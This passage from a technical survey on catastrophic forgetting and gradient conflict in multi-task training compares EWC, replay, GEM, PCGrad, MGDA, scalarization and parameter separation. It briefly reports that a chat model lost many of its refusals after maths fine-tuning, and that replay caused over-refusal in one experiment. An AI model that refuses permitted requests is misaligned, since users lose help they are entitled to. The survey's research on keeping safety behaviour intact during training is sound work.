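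Researchers trained a small network on six tasks and varied how much the last one differed from the first. They measured backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks between learning them and the end of training. Backward transfer was −22.4 points when the last task used the same image classes as the first and −26.5 when it used entirely different ones. That difference is small compared with the total forgetting, probably because the four tasks in between caused most of it. On handwritten digits with shuffled pixels, backward transfer fell from +0.6 to −5.5 points as the last task's shuffling became completely different from the first's. The network also forgot more when each task had more data. On the shuffled digits, backward transfer fell from +3.0 points with 1,500 examples per task to −15.6 with 5,000.

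| Analysis | Model | What varies between tasks | As tasks become more alike, forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, same answer | Linear | Overlap of the inputs | Rises, then falls |
| Two inputs, opposite answers | Linear | Overlap of the inputs | Rises |
| Lee and colleagues (2021) | Two layers, learned features | The function to learn | Rises, then falls |
| Lin and colleagues, two tasks | Linear, more parameters than examples | The function to learn | Falls |
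| Lin and colleagues, four tasks | Same | The function in the first two tasks | Can rise |
| Cao and colleagues | Convex losses, one pass | The best weights for each task | Falls (upper bound) |

Most of these differences follow from the product of overlap and remaining error in the two-input example. Lin and colleagues draw every task's inputs from the same distribution, so task similarity affects only the remaining error, which grows with the distance between the tasks. In the example with matching answers, greater similarity raises the overlap and lowers the remaining error, so forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity. Learned features produce a peak for a similar reason, because similar tasks use the same hidden units but need to change them less. Lee and colleagues also cite Doan and colleagues' analysis of networks whose features barely change, where similarity increased forgetting.

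The similarity scales also differ. The student's scale ends at V = 0, where the tasks are unrelated and the idle unit can absorb the new one. The linear theory's scale extends past unrelated tasks to tasks with opposite answers. Lin and colleagues suggest that these are the tasks other researchers have described as having intermediate similarity, because they share features but pull the weights in opposite directions.

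The disagreement matters for choosing the order of tasks. Lin and colleagues found that alternating between dissimilar tasks minimized forgetting in several special cases. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, training on two similar tasks back to back worked better, with backward transfer of +2.0 points on the image classes, compared with −0.5 when the tasks were five positions apart. Under their bound, either order can be better, depending on how strongly one pass of training pulls the model toward the current task.

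### Elastic weight consolidation

If a developer can't change the tasks or their order, the remaining option is to change the training rule. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered to the old task. Training on the new task then minimizes

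L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how important that weight was, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each weight behaves as if a spring tied it to its old value, with stiffer springs on the important weights.

The importance Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the model's output probabilities change as the weights change. Near a minimum, this matrix matches the curvature of the loss, so the penalty approximates the curvature term in the Taylor expansion of the old task's loss. The penalty omits the first-order term because the gradient is close to zero near the minimum. Researchers estimate Fᵢ by averaging squared gradients over a sample of the old data, and *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) found that 200 images were enough for a stable estimate.

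EWC keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, one number per weight, so it ignores how pairs of weights act together. In the two-input example with c = 0.5, suppose x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.5, 0.87). The Fisher values are 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. The penalty holds the first weight at 1 and leaves the second free to move to 0.58, which gives the right output on both inputs. But if we rotate both inputs by 45 degrees, x₁ becomes (0.71, 0.71) and both weights get a Fisher value of 0.5. The penalty now resists change equally in every direction, so it can protect x₁ only by limiting what the model learns about x₂. With a loss of half the squared error and λ = 2, the penalty reduces the error on x₁ from 0.25 to 0.125 but leaves an error of 0.25 on x₂.

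Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a sequence of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed way. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. An equal penalty on changing any weight preserved them but prevented the network from learning new ones properly. With EWC, the network retained the earlier tasks and learned the new ones, and its error rate grew only modestly as tasks accumulated. They also trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level. With plain training, the total across all ten games stayed below 1 because the agent never learned to play more than one game at a time. With EWC it learned several, although the network also had a few parameters reserved for each game.

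Besides relying on a diagonal approximation, the penalty describes the old loss well only near the old weights, so long training on a very different task can move the weights to where the penalty is inaccurate. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) also notes that the original derivation covered only two tasks and that Huszár (2018) questioned using the penalty for more than two.

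### Replay and gradient episodic memory

Replay is simpler. The developer keeps some examples from the old task, or trains a model to generate similar ones, and mixes them into training on the new task. In the two-input example with matching answers, refitting x₁ after x₂ leaves an error of c²(1 − c) on x₂, and each further switch between the inputs multiplies the error by c. With c = 0.5, the error goes from 0.25 to 0.125 to 0.0625. With opposite answers and c = 0.9, it shrinks by only a tenth each time, so the model needs many more repetitions to learn both.

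Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues compared replay with EWC in their student network. Replay worked far better when the teachers were nearly identical or unrelated, but EWC led to less forgetting at intermediate similarity, even when replay included an old example in every training step. In that range, resetting the student to random weights and training it on both teachers together gave better results on both tasks than continuing from the first solution. Cao and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Mahdaviyeh and colleagues that replay can increase forgetting in some linear models.

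Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, use stored examples as a limit on each step instead of as extra training data. Their method, GEM, computes the gradient g of the new task and the gradient gₖ of the loss on the stored examples from each earlier task k. It then requires

g·gₖ ≥ 0 for every earlier task k

so that, to first order, the step doesn't raise any old task's loss. If g breaks the rule, GEM replaces it with the closest vector that satisfies it. For example, if the stored refusal gradient is (2, 1), GEM would change a maths gradient of (−1, 1) to (−0.6, 1.2), whose dot product with the refusal gradient is zero. Unlike EWC, the rule lets old tasks improve, since it blocks only changes that make them worse. Some related methods store only old gradients and keep new updates at right angles to them, an approach that researchers have also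 applied to safety training.

Just after the old task, the gradient on the stored examples is close to zero, so GEM hardly restricts the first step. In the two-input example, that step creates a small error on x₁. The stored gradient then has a direction, and GEM blocks further steps that would increase the error. With a learning rate of 0.01, the error on x₁ stops at about 0.0025 instead of reaching 0.25.

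Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM on 20 tasks in which a network classified digits rotated by different angles, with 1,000 examples per task. After one pass over the data, GEM's average accuracy was 86%, compared with 55% for EWC and 53% for plain training. A network trained on all the tasks shuffled together scored 83%. With five passes per task, plain training fell to 43%, while GEM reached 89%. On a benchmark of photographs, GEM's accuracy rose from 49% to 65% as its memory grew from 200 to 5,120 examples. GEM requires an extra gradient calculation for every earlier task at each training step.

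### Forgetting in large pretrained models

All of these tests used small networks, nearly all of which started from random weights. Pretraining might reduce forgetting. French describes an experiment by McRae and Hetherington in which a network pretrained on a random sample from a highly regular domain no longer suffered catastrophic forgetting when it learned more of that domain. The new examples resembled the earlier ones, so there was little error left to correct.

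A model with 7 billion parameters can still forget after a small fine-tuning run. In Alssum and colleagues' experiment, LLaMA2-7B lost many of its refusals after fine-tuning on 5,000 maths problems, perhaps a few million tokens. Lin and colleagues' formula predicts almost no forgetting in this case, because it makes forgetting proportional to n/p, which vanishes as the number of parameters p grows. But the formula assumes independent random inputs, which barely overlap when there are billions of parameters. The gradients of real texts overlap much more, as *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) found even for unrelated tasks under SFT.

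A fall in a language model's test score may exaggerate how much the model has forgotten, because such scores resemble the strict test of 1989. Kotha and colleagues' evidence that the underlying ability survives fine-tuning fits better with the quick relearning that Hetherington and Seidenberg found. Counting how many old examples a model needs to recover its score would help show whether the ability was lost or survived.

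Replay is also easier to scale than the other two methods. For a model with 7 billion parameters, EWC has to store 14 billion extra numbers, the old weights and their Fisher values, and GEM needs another full gradient for each old task. Replay needs only the old data, and perhaps not much of it. To preserve refusals, Alssum and colleagues replayed safety examples equal to only 5% of the maths data, although they also penalized drift from the model's earlier outputs. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had rejected that kind of penalty because holding old outputs constant also prevents later training from improving them. Holding them constant may be an advantage for refusals, because replay caused over-refusal in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment.

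## Does removing gradient conflict improve multi-task training?

GEM changes a new task's gradient so that it no longer opposes the gradients of earlier tasks. Many optimizers do something similar in joint training, where every task's gradient is available at each step. The papers that introduce them usually report better results than training on the plain sum of the losses. Since 2022, several groups have repeated these comparisons, tuning this baseline more carefully, and most of the gains have disappeared.

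### PCGrad

Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients), edits the task gradients before the optimizer uses them. It compares each task's gradient gᵢ with the gradients of the other tasks, in random order. Wherever the dot product with another gradient gⱼ is negative, it replaces gᵢ with

gᵢ − (gᵢ·gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖²) gⱼ

PCGrad removes the part of gᵢ that points against gⱼ and leaves gradients that don't conflict unchanged. It then adds up the resulting gradients and passes the sum to an ordinary optimizer such as Adam.

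In the earlier example, the maths gradient is (1, 2) and the refusal gradient is (2, −2), with a dot product of −2. The squared length of the refusal gradient is 8, so the maths gradient becomes (1, 2) + 0.25 × (2, −2) = (1.5, 1.5). The squared length of the maths gradient is 5, so the refusal gradient becomes (2, −2) + 0.4 × (1, 2) = (2.4, −1.2). Each edited gradient is at right angles to the other task's original gradient. The edited gradients sum to (3.9, 0.3), compared with (3, 0) for the original gradients.

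To first order, a descent step along the new sum lowers the maths loss by 4.5η and the refusal loss by 7.2η, while the plain sum lowers them by 3η and 6η. Part of this improvement comes from the step being 30% longer. The edit matters more when the refusal gradient is ten times larger. The plain sum then raises the maths loss by 15η, but PCGrad still lowers it by 4.5η, because the edited refusal gradient has no first-order effect on maths. With two tasks, PCGrad never raises either task's loss to first order. With three or more it can, because removing the conflict with one gradient may create a conflict with another.

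Yu and colleagues hypothesize that gradient conflict does harm when it coincides with unequal gradient sizes and high curvature, a combination they call the "tragic triad". They prove that one PCGrad step reaches a lower total loss than one plain gradient step if the cosine is at or below the negative of the size similarity, and the curvature and learning rate are both large enough. In the example, the cosine is −0.32 and the size similarity is 0.97, so the first condition fails. If the refusal gradient were ten times larger, the similarity would drop to 0.16 and that first condition would hold. In theory, PCGrad stops wherever two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, even if the total loss could still fall, but Yu and colleagues argue that the noise in small batches makes this unlikely in practice.

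Their most striking results came from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. With PCGrad, a single network learned all the tasks in the 10-task version and about 70% of those in the 50-task version. Without it, a single network failed to learn half of the tasks in either version. Training a separate network for each task eventually worked as well as PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples for the 10 tasks and 15 million more for the 50. On 20 image-recognition tasks, PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for separate networks. To test the hypothesis, Yu and colleagues tracked the first 100 training iterations on two robot tasks. The harmful combination of conditions was common until the network began to learn the second task, and then became rarer.

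### Five other optimizers

The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) considers every weighted average of the task gradients and follows the shortest one. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted it to deep networks. For two tasks, the weight on g_A is

α = (g_B − g_A)·g_B / ‖g_A − g_B‖²

limited to the range from 0 to 1. In the example α is 10/17, or about 0.59, and the step is along (1.41, 0.35). This lowers both losses by 2.12η. The two improvements are equal because the averages of two gradients form a straight line, and the shortest vector to a line meets it at a right angle, which gives that vector the same dot product with both gradients. If the shortest average is zero, the model is at a Pareto stationary point, where no small step improves every task. MGDA stops there. For example, with gradients of (1, 0) and (−3, 0), the plain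 sum would keep going, because it would lower the second loss by 6η and raise the first by only 2η.

Sener and Koltun argue that minimizing a weighted sum of task losses makes sense only when tasks don't compete, which they think is rare. They aim instead for Pareto optimality. A model is Pareto optimal if no other setting of its parameters improves one task without making another worse, and the set of all Pareto optimal trade-offs is the Pareto front. MGDA is designed to reach a point on the front, but the developer can't choose which one.

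GradNorm (Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2017) changes only the size of each task's gradient, by adjusting the weight on its loss during training. It measures each gradient's length at the last shared layer and moves it toward the average length across tasks multiplied by (rᵢ)^α. The value of rᵢ is high for a task whose loss has fallen less than the others', so slower tasks get larger gradients. The developer chooses α to set how strong this effect is. On photographs of rooms, a network trained with equal weights had an error of 0.192 at predicting the orientation of surfaces, compared with 0.169 for a network trained on that task alone. GradNorm cut the error to 0.174, which removed most of the negative transfer. A version with fixed weights reached 0.171 and also did slightly better than full GradNorm on one of the other two tasks.

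*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces CAGrad, which searches within a distance c‖g₀‖ of the average gradient g₀ for the step that maximises the smallest improvement across tasks. With c = 0, this is ordinary gradient descent, and as c grows very large the direction approaches MGDA's. Liu and colleagues prove that for any c below 1, training converges to a stationary point of the average loss, so unlike MGDA it doesn't stop at an arbitrary trade-off. In the example with c = 0.5, the average gradient (1.5, 0) becomes about (2.05, 0.51), and both losses fall by 3.07η. The average gradient would lower the maths loss by only 1.5η.

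*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) models the choice of each update step as a negotiation between tasks. Each task's payoff is the first-order decrease in its loss, and making no update gives every task a payoff of zero. The paper's method, Nash-MTL, chooses the step that maximizes the product of the payoffs, a solution John Nash proposed for such games. Multiplying one task's loss by ten multiplies the product by ten for every possible step, so the chosen step stays the same. With two tasks, the method scales both gradients to the same length and adds them.

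Most of these methods need a separate gradient for every task at each step, which takes time and memory. *FAMO* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) instead uses recent changes in the losses to adjust the task weights, so that all the losses fall at similar relative rates. Its time and memory per step don't grow with the number of tasks, and in the paper's experiments it did as well as or better than the methods that need every gradient.

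At any single step, each of these optimizers follows a weighted sum of the original gradients. For example, PCGrad's step of (3.9, 0.3) equals 1.4 times the maths gradient plus 1.25 times the refusal gradient. The optimizers choose the weights differently, and their choices diverge when one gradient is much larger. The table sets the refusal gradient to (20, −20) and scales every step to length 1, so it shows first-order changes in loss per unit moved. It leaves out FAMO, whose weights depend on earlier steps.

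| Method | Weight on maths for each 1 on refusal | Change in maths loss | Change in refusal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | +0.54 | −28.2 |
| PCGrad | 4.9 | −0.16 | −26.1 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | 7.2 | −0.57 | −23.6 |
| Nash-MTL, or GradNorm at its target with α = 0 | 12.6 | −1.31 | −16.5 |
| MGDA | 32.8 | −2.06 | −2.06 |

### The case for a weighted sum

If every optimizer is choosing weights for the task losses, a developer could instead fix the weights throughout training and minimize the weighted sum, which is called scalarization. A model that minimizes a weighted sum with positive weights is always Pareto optimal, since any change that improved one task without harming another would lower the sum. If the losses are convex, some set of weights also leads to each point on the Pareto front. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods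 in Deep Learning Even Help?* that no optimizer can then beat well-chosen weights, given enough training. Neural network losses aren't convex, so the researchers tested the claim by experiment.

Xin and colleagues trained models to translate from English into French and one other language, either Chinese, German or Romanian. They kept the models small so that the languages would compete for capacity. For the weighted sum, they varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90% and tried six learning rates for each share, a total of 54 models per language pair. They then trained models with MGDA, GradNorm, PCGrad and two similar optimizers. With French and Chinese, every optimizer's results fell on the trade-off curve produced by the weighted sums. In most runs, the weights that the optimizers assigned to the languages barely changed during training, so the optimizers behaved much like fixed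 weights.

Romanian had only 610,000 training examples, compared with 41 million for French. Sampling the two languages at about 30% and 70% gave the best test results on both. The optimizers kept the two languages' weights nearly equal and did significantly worse, although their training losses were on the same trade-off curve as before.

Computing separate gradients cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. Xin and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a model with four times as many layers on a weighted sum of the task losses, and the larger model improved the whole trade-off curve. Increasing model size therefore reduced the competition between languages, which editing the gradients had not done.

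*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) makes the stronger claim that even equal weights are enough. Kurin and colleagues compared the plain sum with PCGrad, MGDA and several other optimizers on three image benchmarks: pairs of overlaid handwritten digits, 40 yes-or-no attributes of celebrity faces (CelebA), and street scenes in which the model labels objects and estimates depth (Cityscapes). They trained the plain sum with standard safeguards against memorizing the training data, such as weight decay, early stopping and dropout, which switches off random units during training. No optimizer consistently beat it. On CelebA, PCGrad took about 35 times as long per pass over the data as the plain sum.

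Kurin and colleagues also repeated Yu and colleagues' Meta-World experiment. After they normalized the rewards differently, stored more past experience and added weight decay, the plain sum of task losses matched PCGrad on the 10 tasks. On the 50 tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference wasn't significant. One run took 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad. Kurin and colleagues think the plain sum did badly in the original experiment because the rewards hadn't been normalized.

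Kurin and colleagues argue that the optimizers act as regularizers, reducing memorization. When the network was trained on CelebA without any safeguards against memorization, minimizing the plain sum of the losses and using most of the optimizers both soon brought each task's training loss close to its minimum, so conflict hadn't prevented the network from fitting all 40 tasks. The optimizers mainly delayed the drop in accuracy on new images, as weight decay does. MGDA, for example, can stop where the total loss could still go down, which works like ending training early.

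Two studies disagree about whether task weights need tuning. In Cityscapes, the loss for labeling objects is about ten times the loss for depth, yet Kurin and colleagues found that equal weights did as well as multi-task optimizers. In Xin and colleagues' larger search, most of the best trade-offs gave object labeling a weight below 0.2, and the optimizers did significantly worse than well-chosen weights.

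Poor tuning may explain why earlier papers reached such different conclusions. The table gives classification errors on CelebA from several papers, in percent.

| Source | Sum of losses | MGDA | PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sener and Koltun | 9.62 | 8.25 | not tested |
| Yu and colleagues | not tested | 8.95 | 8.69 |
| Kurin and colleagues | 9.1 | 9.78 | 9.07 |
| Xin and colleagues, test images | 9.23 | 9.53 | 9.35 |
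| Xin and colleagues, validation images | 8.73 | 9.24 | 8.89 |

In the first two rows, the method that the paper proposed did best. MGDA's error varies by more than a point across the table, which is more than the gap between methods in any one of the last three rows. Researchers use validation images to choose settings, so errors on them tend to be too low. Kurin and colleagues list Yu and colleagues' paper among several that reported validation results. In the translation experiments, changing which three learning rates a researcher tried caused six to seven times as much variation in the best result as changing the random seed.

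Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, ran tests on larger image datasets. On one with 345 kinds of object in six visual styles, equal weights gave 46.8% accuracy, PCGrad gave 42.8%, and weights from an automatic search gave 48.0%. The styles share a single task, though, which is a setting the optimizers weren't designed for. On CelebA, all the methods were within about 0.1 points of each other. Royer and colleagues also counted gradient conflicts during training and found that they became more frequent toward the end, while the loss kept falling. Larger models had about as many conflicts as small ones, even though joint training helped the larger models more.

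### Where the optimizers may still have an advantage

Minimizing a weighted sum of task losses can't reach every point on a non-convex Pareto front. Suppose a model could reach losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) or (0.6, 0.6) on two tasks. All three are Pareto optimal, but no set of weights favors the balanced one. If the weights sum to 1, its weighted loss is always 0.6, while at least one of the other two has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less. Royer and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but neither they nor Xin and colleagues saw it cause problems in practice.

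In Navon and colleagues' tests on QM9, a dataset for predicting the properties of molecules, the plain sum did 178% worse on average than separate networks, PCGrad did 126% worse and Nash-MTL 62% worse. A simple baseline that adds up the logarithms of the losses, and so ignores their scale, did 78% worse. This baseline doesn't need a separate gradient for each task, yet it closed 86% of the gap between the plain sum and Nash-MTL, so most of the problem was the scale of the losses. The comparison didn't include a search over fixed weights. Nash-MTL did only 16 percentage points better than the logarithmic baseline, which is far less than the negative transfer that remained.

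Reinforcement learning for robots may be another exception, because a single task often sums many rewards. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) argues that summing the rewards hides conflicts between them. Its method trains a network with a separate output to estimate the value of each reward, so that each reward has its own gradient, and then applies PCGrad's projection in order of priority. Xin and colleagues had left open whether their findings apply to reinforcement learning, and Kurin and colleagues tested separate robot tasks rather than one task with many rewards.

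Other recent work accepts part of the criticism. *AutoScale* (2025) trains on a weighted sum but chooses the weights using measures such as the cosine between gradients and how similar they are in size. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) introduces a method that matches or beats PCGrad, MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO on pairs of overlaid digit or clothing images, without extra computation. The paper says these tasks conflict only weakly and credits the gain to positive transfer, so the result isn't evidence that removing conflict helps.

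*Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026) defends gradient editing more directly, arguing that loss weights change only how the losses add up and leave conflicts between gradient directions unresolved. In one sense this is wrong, because PCGrad's edit also amounts to choosing loss weights, although it can choose new ones at each step, unlike fixed weighting. The paper also cites evidence that training toward flatter regions of the loss, where a step for one task affects the others less, reduces conflict. However, another set of experiments found that flatter regions don't necessarily mean less negative transfer.

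### Conflict during training and accuracy afterwards

Mueller and colleagues asked why the optimizers so often fail to help. They studied five multi-task settings, four with images and one, GLUE, with eight language tasks. They tuned the training settings and repeated each run with three random seeds. Joint training usually ended with a higher training loss than training on one task, as the conflict account predicts. But early in training, when the loss was in some cases more than a million times its final value, the tasks that gained from joint training had already separated from those that lost. At the same training loss, the jointly trained model was already better or worse on new examples than the single-task model, as in their clothing-image experiment.

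This timing is hard to explain if conflict causes negative transfer by preventing the network from fitting its tasks, because a jointly trained model should then be about as accurate as a single-task model with the same training loss. The results suggest instead that the other tasks change which solution the network moves toward.

They then looked for some other property of training that would separate gains from losses. They tried three that researchers had linked to accuracy on new data:

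- sharpness, the most that the loss can rise after a small change to the weights;
- the size of the Fisher information early in training;
- the disagreement between the gradients of individual examples.

PCGrad, MGDA and GradNorm did not improve multi-task training. Compared with single-task networks, one network trained on 20 image tasks was 8.8 points less accurate on fruit and vegetables and 3.9 points more accurate on large herbivores, yet its solution was sharper on both tasks. The three methods changed accuracy on few tasks, and those changes didn't come from better training. On the image tasks where PCGrad made a difference, it ended with a higher training loss and a flatter solution, whether accuracy rose or fell.

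The test in which conflict barely correlated with accuracy on new images was narrower, with only three of the 20 image tasks as targets. Each target was trained with enough helper tasks to make 2, 5, 10 or 20 in total. Mueller and colleagues measured the cosine between the target task's gradient and the sum of all the gradients, averaged over 200 batches. Lower cosines were associated with sharper solutions, larger Fisher information and more disagreement between examples.

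That measure depends on the number of tasks as well as on conflict. If 20 tasks had equal-length gradients at right angles to each other, the cosine between any one gradient and the sum would be about 0.22. With two such tasks it would be 0.71, although there is no conflict in either case. Runs with more helpers also include more training images, which might improve accuracy and hide some harm from conflict. The lack of correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. The optimizer comparisons don't have these problems, because they keep the tasks the same and change only how training combines the gradients. They also found little benefit from removing conflict.

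Together, the experiments support a limited role for gradient conflict. Conflict can slow training or leave a task underfitted, especially when one loss is much larger than another, and reweighting the losses usually fixes that. It doesn't explain why a network that fits all its tasks does worse on new examples of one of them. Xin and colleagues' translation results are consistent with this. With French and Chinese, the network memorized little, so training loss and test loss agreed, and the loss weights determined the trade-off. With Romanian, the result depended on how heavily training weighted the small dataset.

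### What remains open for large language models

Most of these experiments used small networks that started from random weights and had a separate output layer for each task. A chat model uses one set of output probabilities for all tasks, so "Sorry" and "Sure" compete directly. In Mueller and colleagues' study, only one of the five settings covered language, and the test of whether conflict predicts accuracy used only images.

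These comparisons also used test examples similar to the training data, whereas safety evaluations often deliberately use requests that differ from it. A model trained with a weighted sum of the losses could match one trained with PCGrad on ordinary requests but refuse fewer unusual ones, and none of these comparisons included such a test. Researchers have since applied several of the optimizers to alignment rewards, where the goals can conflict more directly than the French and Chinese tasks do.

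In pretraining, there may be little conflict to remove. The *PiKE* experiments seldom found cosines below −0.1 between the gradients of different languages. At that cosine, PCGrad removes a part only a tenth as long as the gradient. It would still need a lot of memory, since storing ten task gradients for a model with 7 billion parameters takes 70 billion numbers. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) resolves conflicts locally instead of treating the whole model's gradient as one vector, which might catch conflicts that a whole-model cosine hides. Recon stops sharing the layers where conflict is most common.

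A weighted sum also requires data from every task. If a company fine-tunes the chat model on maths alone, there is no refusal loss to weight, and the evidence for scalarization doesn't apply. Projection could still be useful there, and researchers have tried using it to protect refusals.

Where a developer does have all the data, the main obstacle to using a weighted sum is finding good weights. Repeating Xin and colleagues' 54 runs per pair of languages with a large language model would be far too expensive, and the number of weight combinations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. In Royer and colleagues' image experiments, the ranking of different weights changed little between smaller and larger models of the same design. If that also holds for language models, a developer could search for weights on a small model and train the large one once.

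## Does giving tasks separate parameters prevent interference?

Loss weights and gradient surgery both leave every task in the same parameters. A developer can instead give each task some parameters of its own. Maths training can't harm refusals through a weight it never changes, whatever the angle between the two tasks' gradients. But a fixed refusal layer will still produce different outputs if maths training changes the layers that feed it. An old task is therefore fully protected only when its own weights and everything upstream of them stay fixed.

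The table lists five designs, from the most sharing to the least.

| Design | What tasks share | What stays fixed | Where interference can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate output heads | All earlier layers (the trunk) | Nothing, unless the developer freezes the trunk | Throughout the trunk |
| Experts with task gates | A pool of sub-networks (experts) | Nothing | Any expert that two tasks both use |
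| One LoRA adapter per task | The original weights | The original weights | When several adapters are active at once |
| Weight masks (PackNet) | Weights that earlier tasks kept | Those weights | Pruning, or use of the wrong mask |
| Progressive networks | Activations of earlier networks | The earlier networks | Use of the wrong network |

### Separate heads and gated experts

With separate heads, each task has its own output layer, but every task still trains the shared trunk. Freezing the trunk protects the old tasks but limits a new task to the features learned for them. In *PackNet*, Mallya and Lazebnik (2017) trained only a new output layer to identify car models, on top of a network trained on ImageNet photographs. The network's test error was 56.4%, compared with 14.0% when they trained the whole network. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) found the same problem in *Progressive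 Neural Networks*, using altered versions of the video game Pong. Networks that had learned one version and could adjust only their output layer for another scored, on average, 35% as much as networks that learned the new version from scratch. This is negative transfer without gradient conflict, since the shared weights were frozen.

A mixture of experts with task gates is a compromise between sharing a trunk and giving each task its own. Several experts process each input, and each task has a gate that sets how much it uses each expert. Task A's gradient on an expert is multiplied by A's gate weight, so the dot product between two tasks' gradients there scales with the product of their gate weights. That product is 0.25 if both tasks give the expert a weight of 0.5, but 0.09 if one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1. Gates can therefore reduce interference, but nothing forces them to specialize.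 In *Recon*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) tested a gated mixture on images that overlay a digit and an item of clothing. It did 0.12% worse on average than separate networks, compared with 0.94% worse for a plain shared trunk, but it was as large as the two separate networks combined.

A stricter version, DEMix, assigns one expert to each kind of text and activates only that expert when processing it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that DEMix performs poorly when some kinds of text are rare, because each expert has to learn basic language from its own share of the data.

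### Designs that freeze what earlier tasks learned

A separate LoRA adapter for each task leaves the original weights untouched, so switching an adapter off restores the original model. An active adapter still affects every input. Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on general text and code, then gave it adapters for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Using one adapter at a time worked about as well as training a separate model on general data plus the adapter's subject. With all four active, performance fell on every subject.

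The earlier two-input example suggests a reason. Suppose the frozen model outputs 0 for both inputs when the right answer is 1, and each adapter is trained on only one input. The adapters add x₁ and x₂ to the weights, so with both active the output on x₁ is 1 + c, where c is the overlap between the inputs, and the error is c. Training one set of weights on x₁ and then x₂ left a smaller error on x₁, c(1 − c), because the second stage only had to correct the error that remained on x₂ after the first.

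PackNet fits several tasks into a network of fixed size. After the network learns its first task, the method sets the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights in each layer to zero, briefly retrains the others to recover accuracy, and then freezes them. The next task trains only the zeroed weights but also uses the frozen ones, and the cycle repeats. If 75% are zeroed each time, the first task keeps 25% of the weights, the second about 19% and the third about 14%. A stored mask records which weights each task uses.

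Mallya and Lazebnik added bird, car and flower classification to the ImageNet network in this way. Error rates on the new tasks were 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points higher than with separate networks, and the combined network took up about a quarter of the storage that the separate networks needed. The initial pruning raised the ImageNet error from 28.4% to 30.9%, but adding the three tasks didn't raise it further. With a method that instead penalizes changes in the old outputs, the ImageNet error reached 39.2%.

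Progressive networks add a whole new network, called a column, for each task. Layer i of the second column computes

h′ᵢ = f(W′ᵢh′ᵢ₋₁ + Uᵢhᵢ₋₁)

where h and h′ are the activations of the first and second columns, W′ is the second column's own weights, U reads the first column's features, and f is a simple nonlinear function. The first column stays fixed and receives nothing back, so the first task can't be forgotten, though it can't improve either. On the Pong variants, two columns scored 209% as much as a network trained from scratch, compared with 181% for ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network. On randomly chosen Atari games the two methods were about equal. The total number of parameters grows with every task.

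PackNet and progressive networks protect an old task only when the network uses that task's mask or column, so the system has to know which task each input belongs to. In image benchmarks this is known because each photograph comes from a known dataset, but users of a chat model don't label their requests. A request to calculate a lethal dose is both a maths problem and a harmful request. If the system handles it with weights added for maths, the model may answer it even though the weights trained for refusal haven't changed.

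### Recon: separating only the layers that conflict

Shi and colleagues first checked whether gradient surgery makes conflict rarer. During ordinary joint training on the overlaid images, the two tasks' gradients had a cosine below −0.01 in 12.6% of measurements. MGDA reduced that share by 7.8% and PCGrad by 3.7%, while CAGrad left it unchanged. The limited effect is unsurprising, because surgery edits gradients only after they conflict, and the tasks still compete for the same weights at the next step.

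Their own method, Recon, changes the network in three stages:

1. Train the shared network for a while, and at each step count the pairs of tasks whose gradients on each layer have a cosine below a chosen threshold.
2. Add up the counts for each layer, and give every task its own copy of the layers with the highest totals.
3. Train the modified network from scratch, with the plain sum of the losses or with any of the surgery methods.

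Recon reduced the share of gradient cosines below −0.01 by 67% to 79%, depending on the optimizer it was combined with. Part of this drop follows by definition, because the count covers only the layers that remain shared, and Recon stops sharing the layers with the worst conflicts. The conflicts were also mild before the change, with only 1.25% of cosines below −0.03.

The accuracy results are better evidence. On the street scenes in Cityscapes, joint training had a relative depth error of 116, compared with 30 for a separate network. Recon reduced it to 43 without hurting object labeling, and made the model 14% larger. On the overlaid images, Shi and colleagues also tried copying randomly chosen layers, or a similar number of randomly chosen parameters. The resulting models were larger than Recon's but did worse in every run. On the 40 face attributes in CelebA, Recon reduced error by only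 0.11 points and made the model 57% larger.

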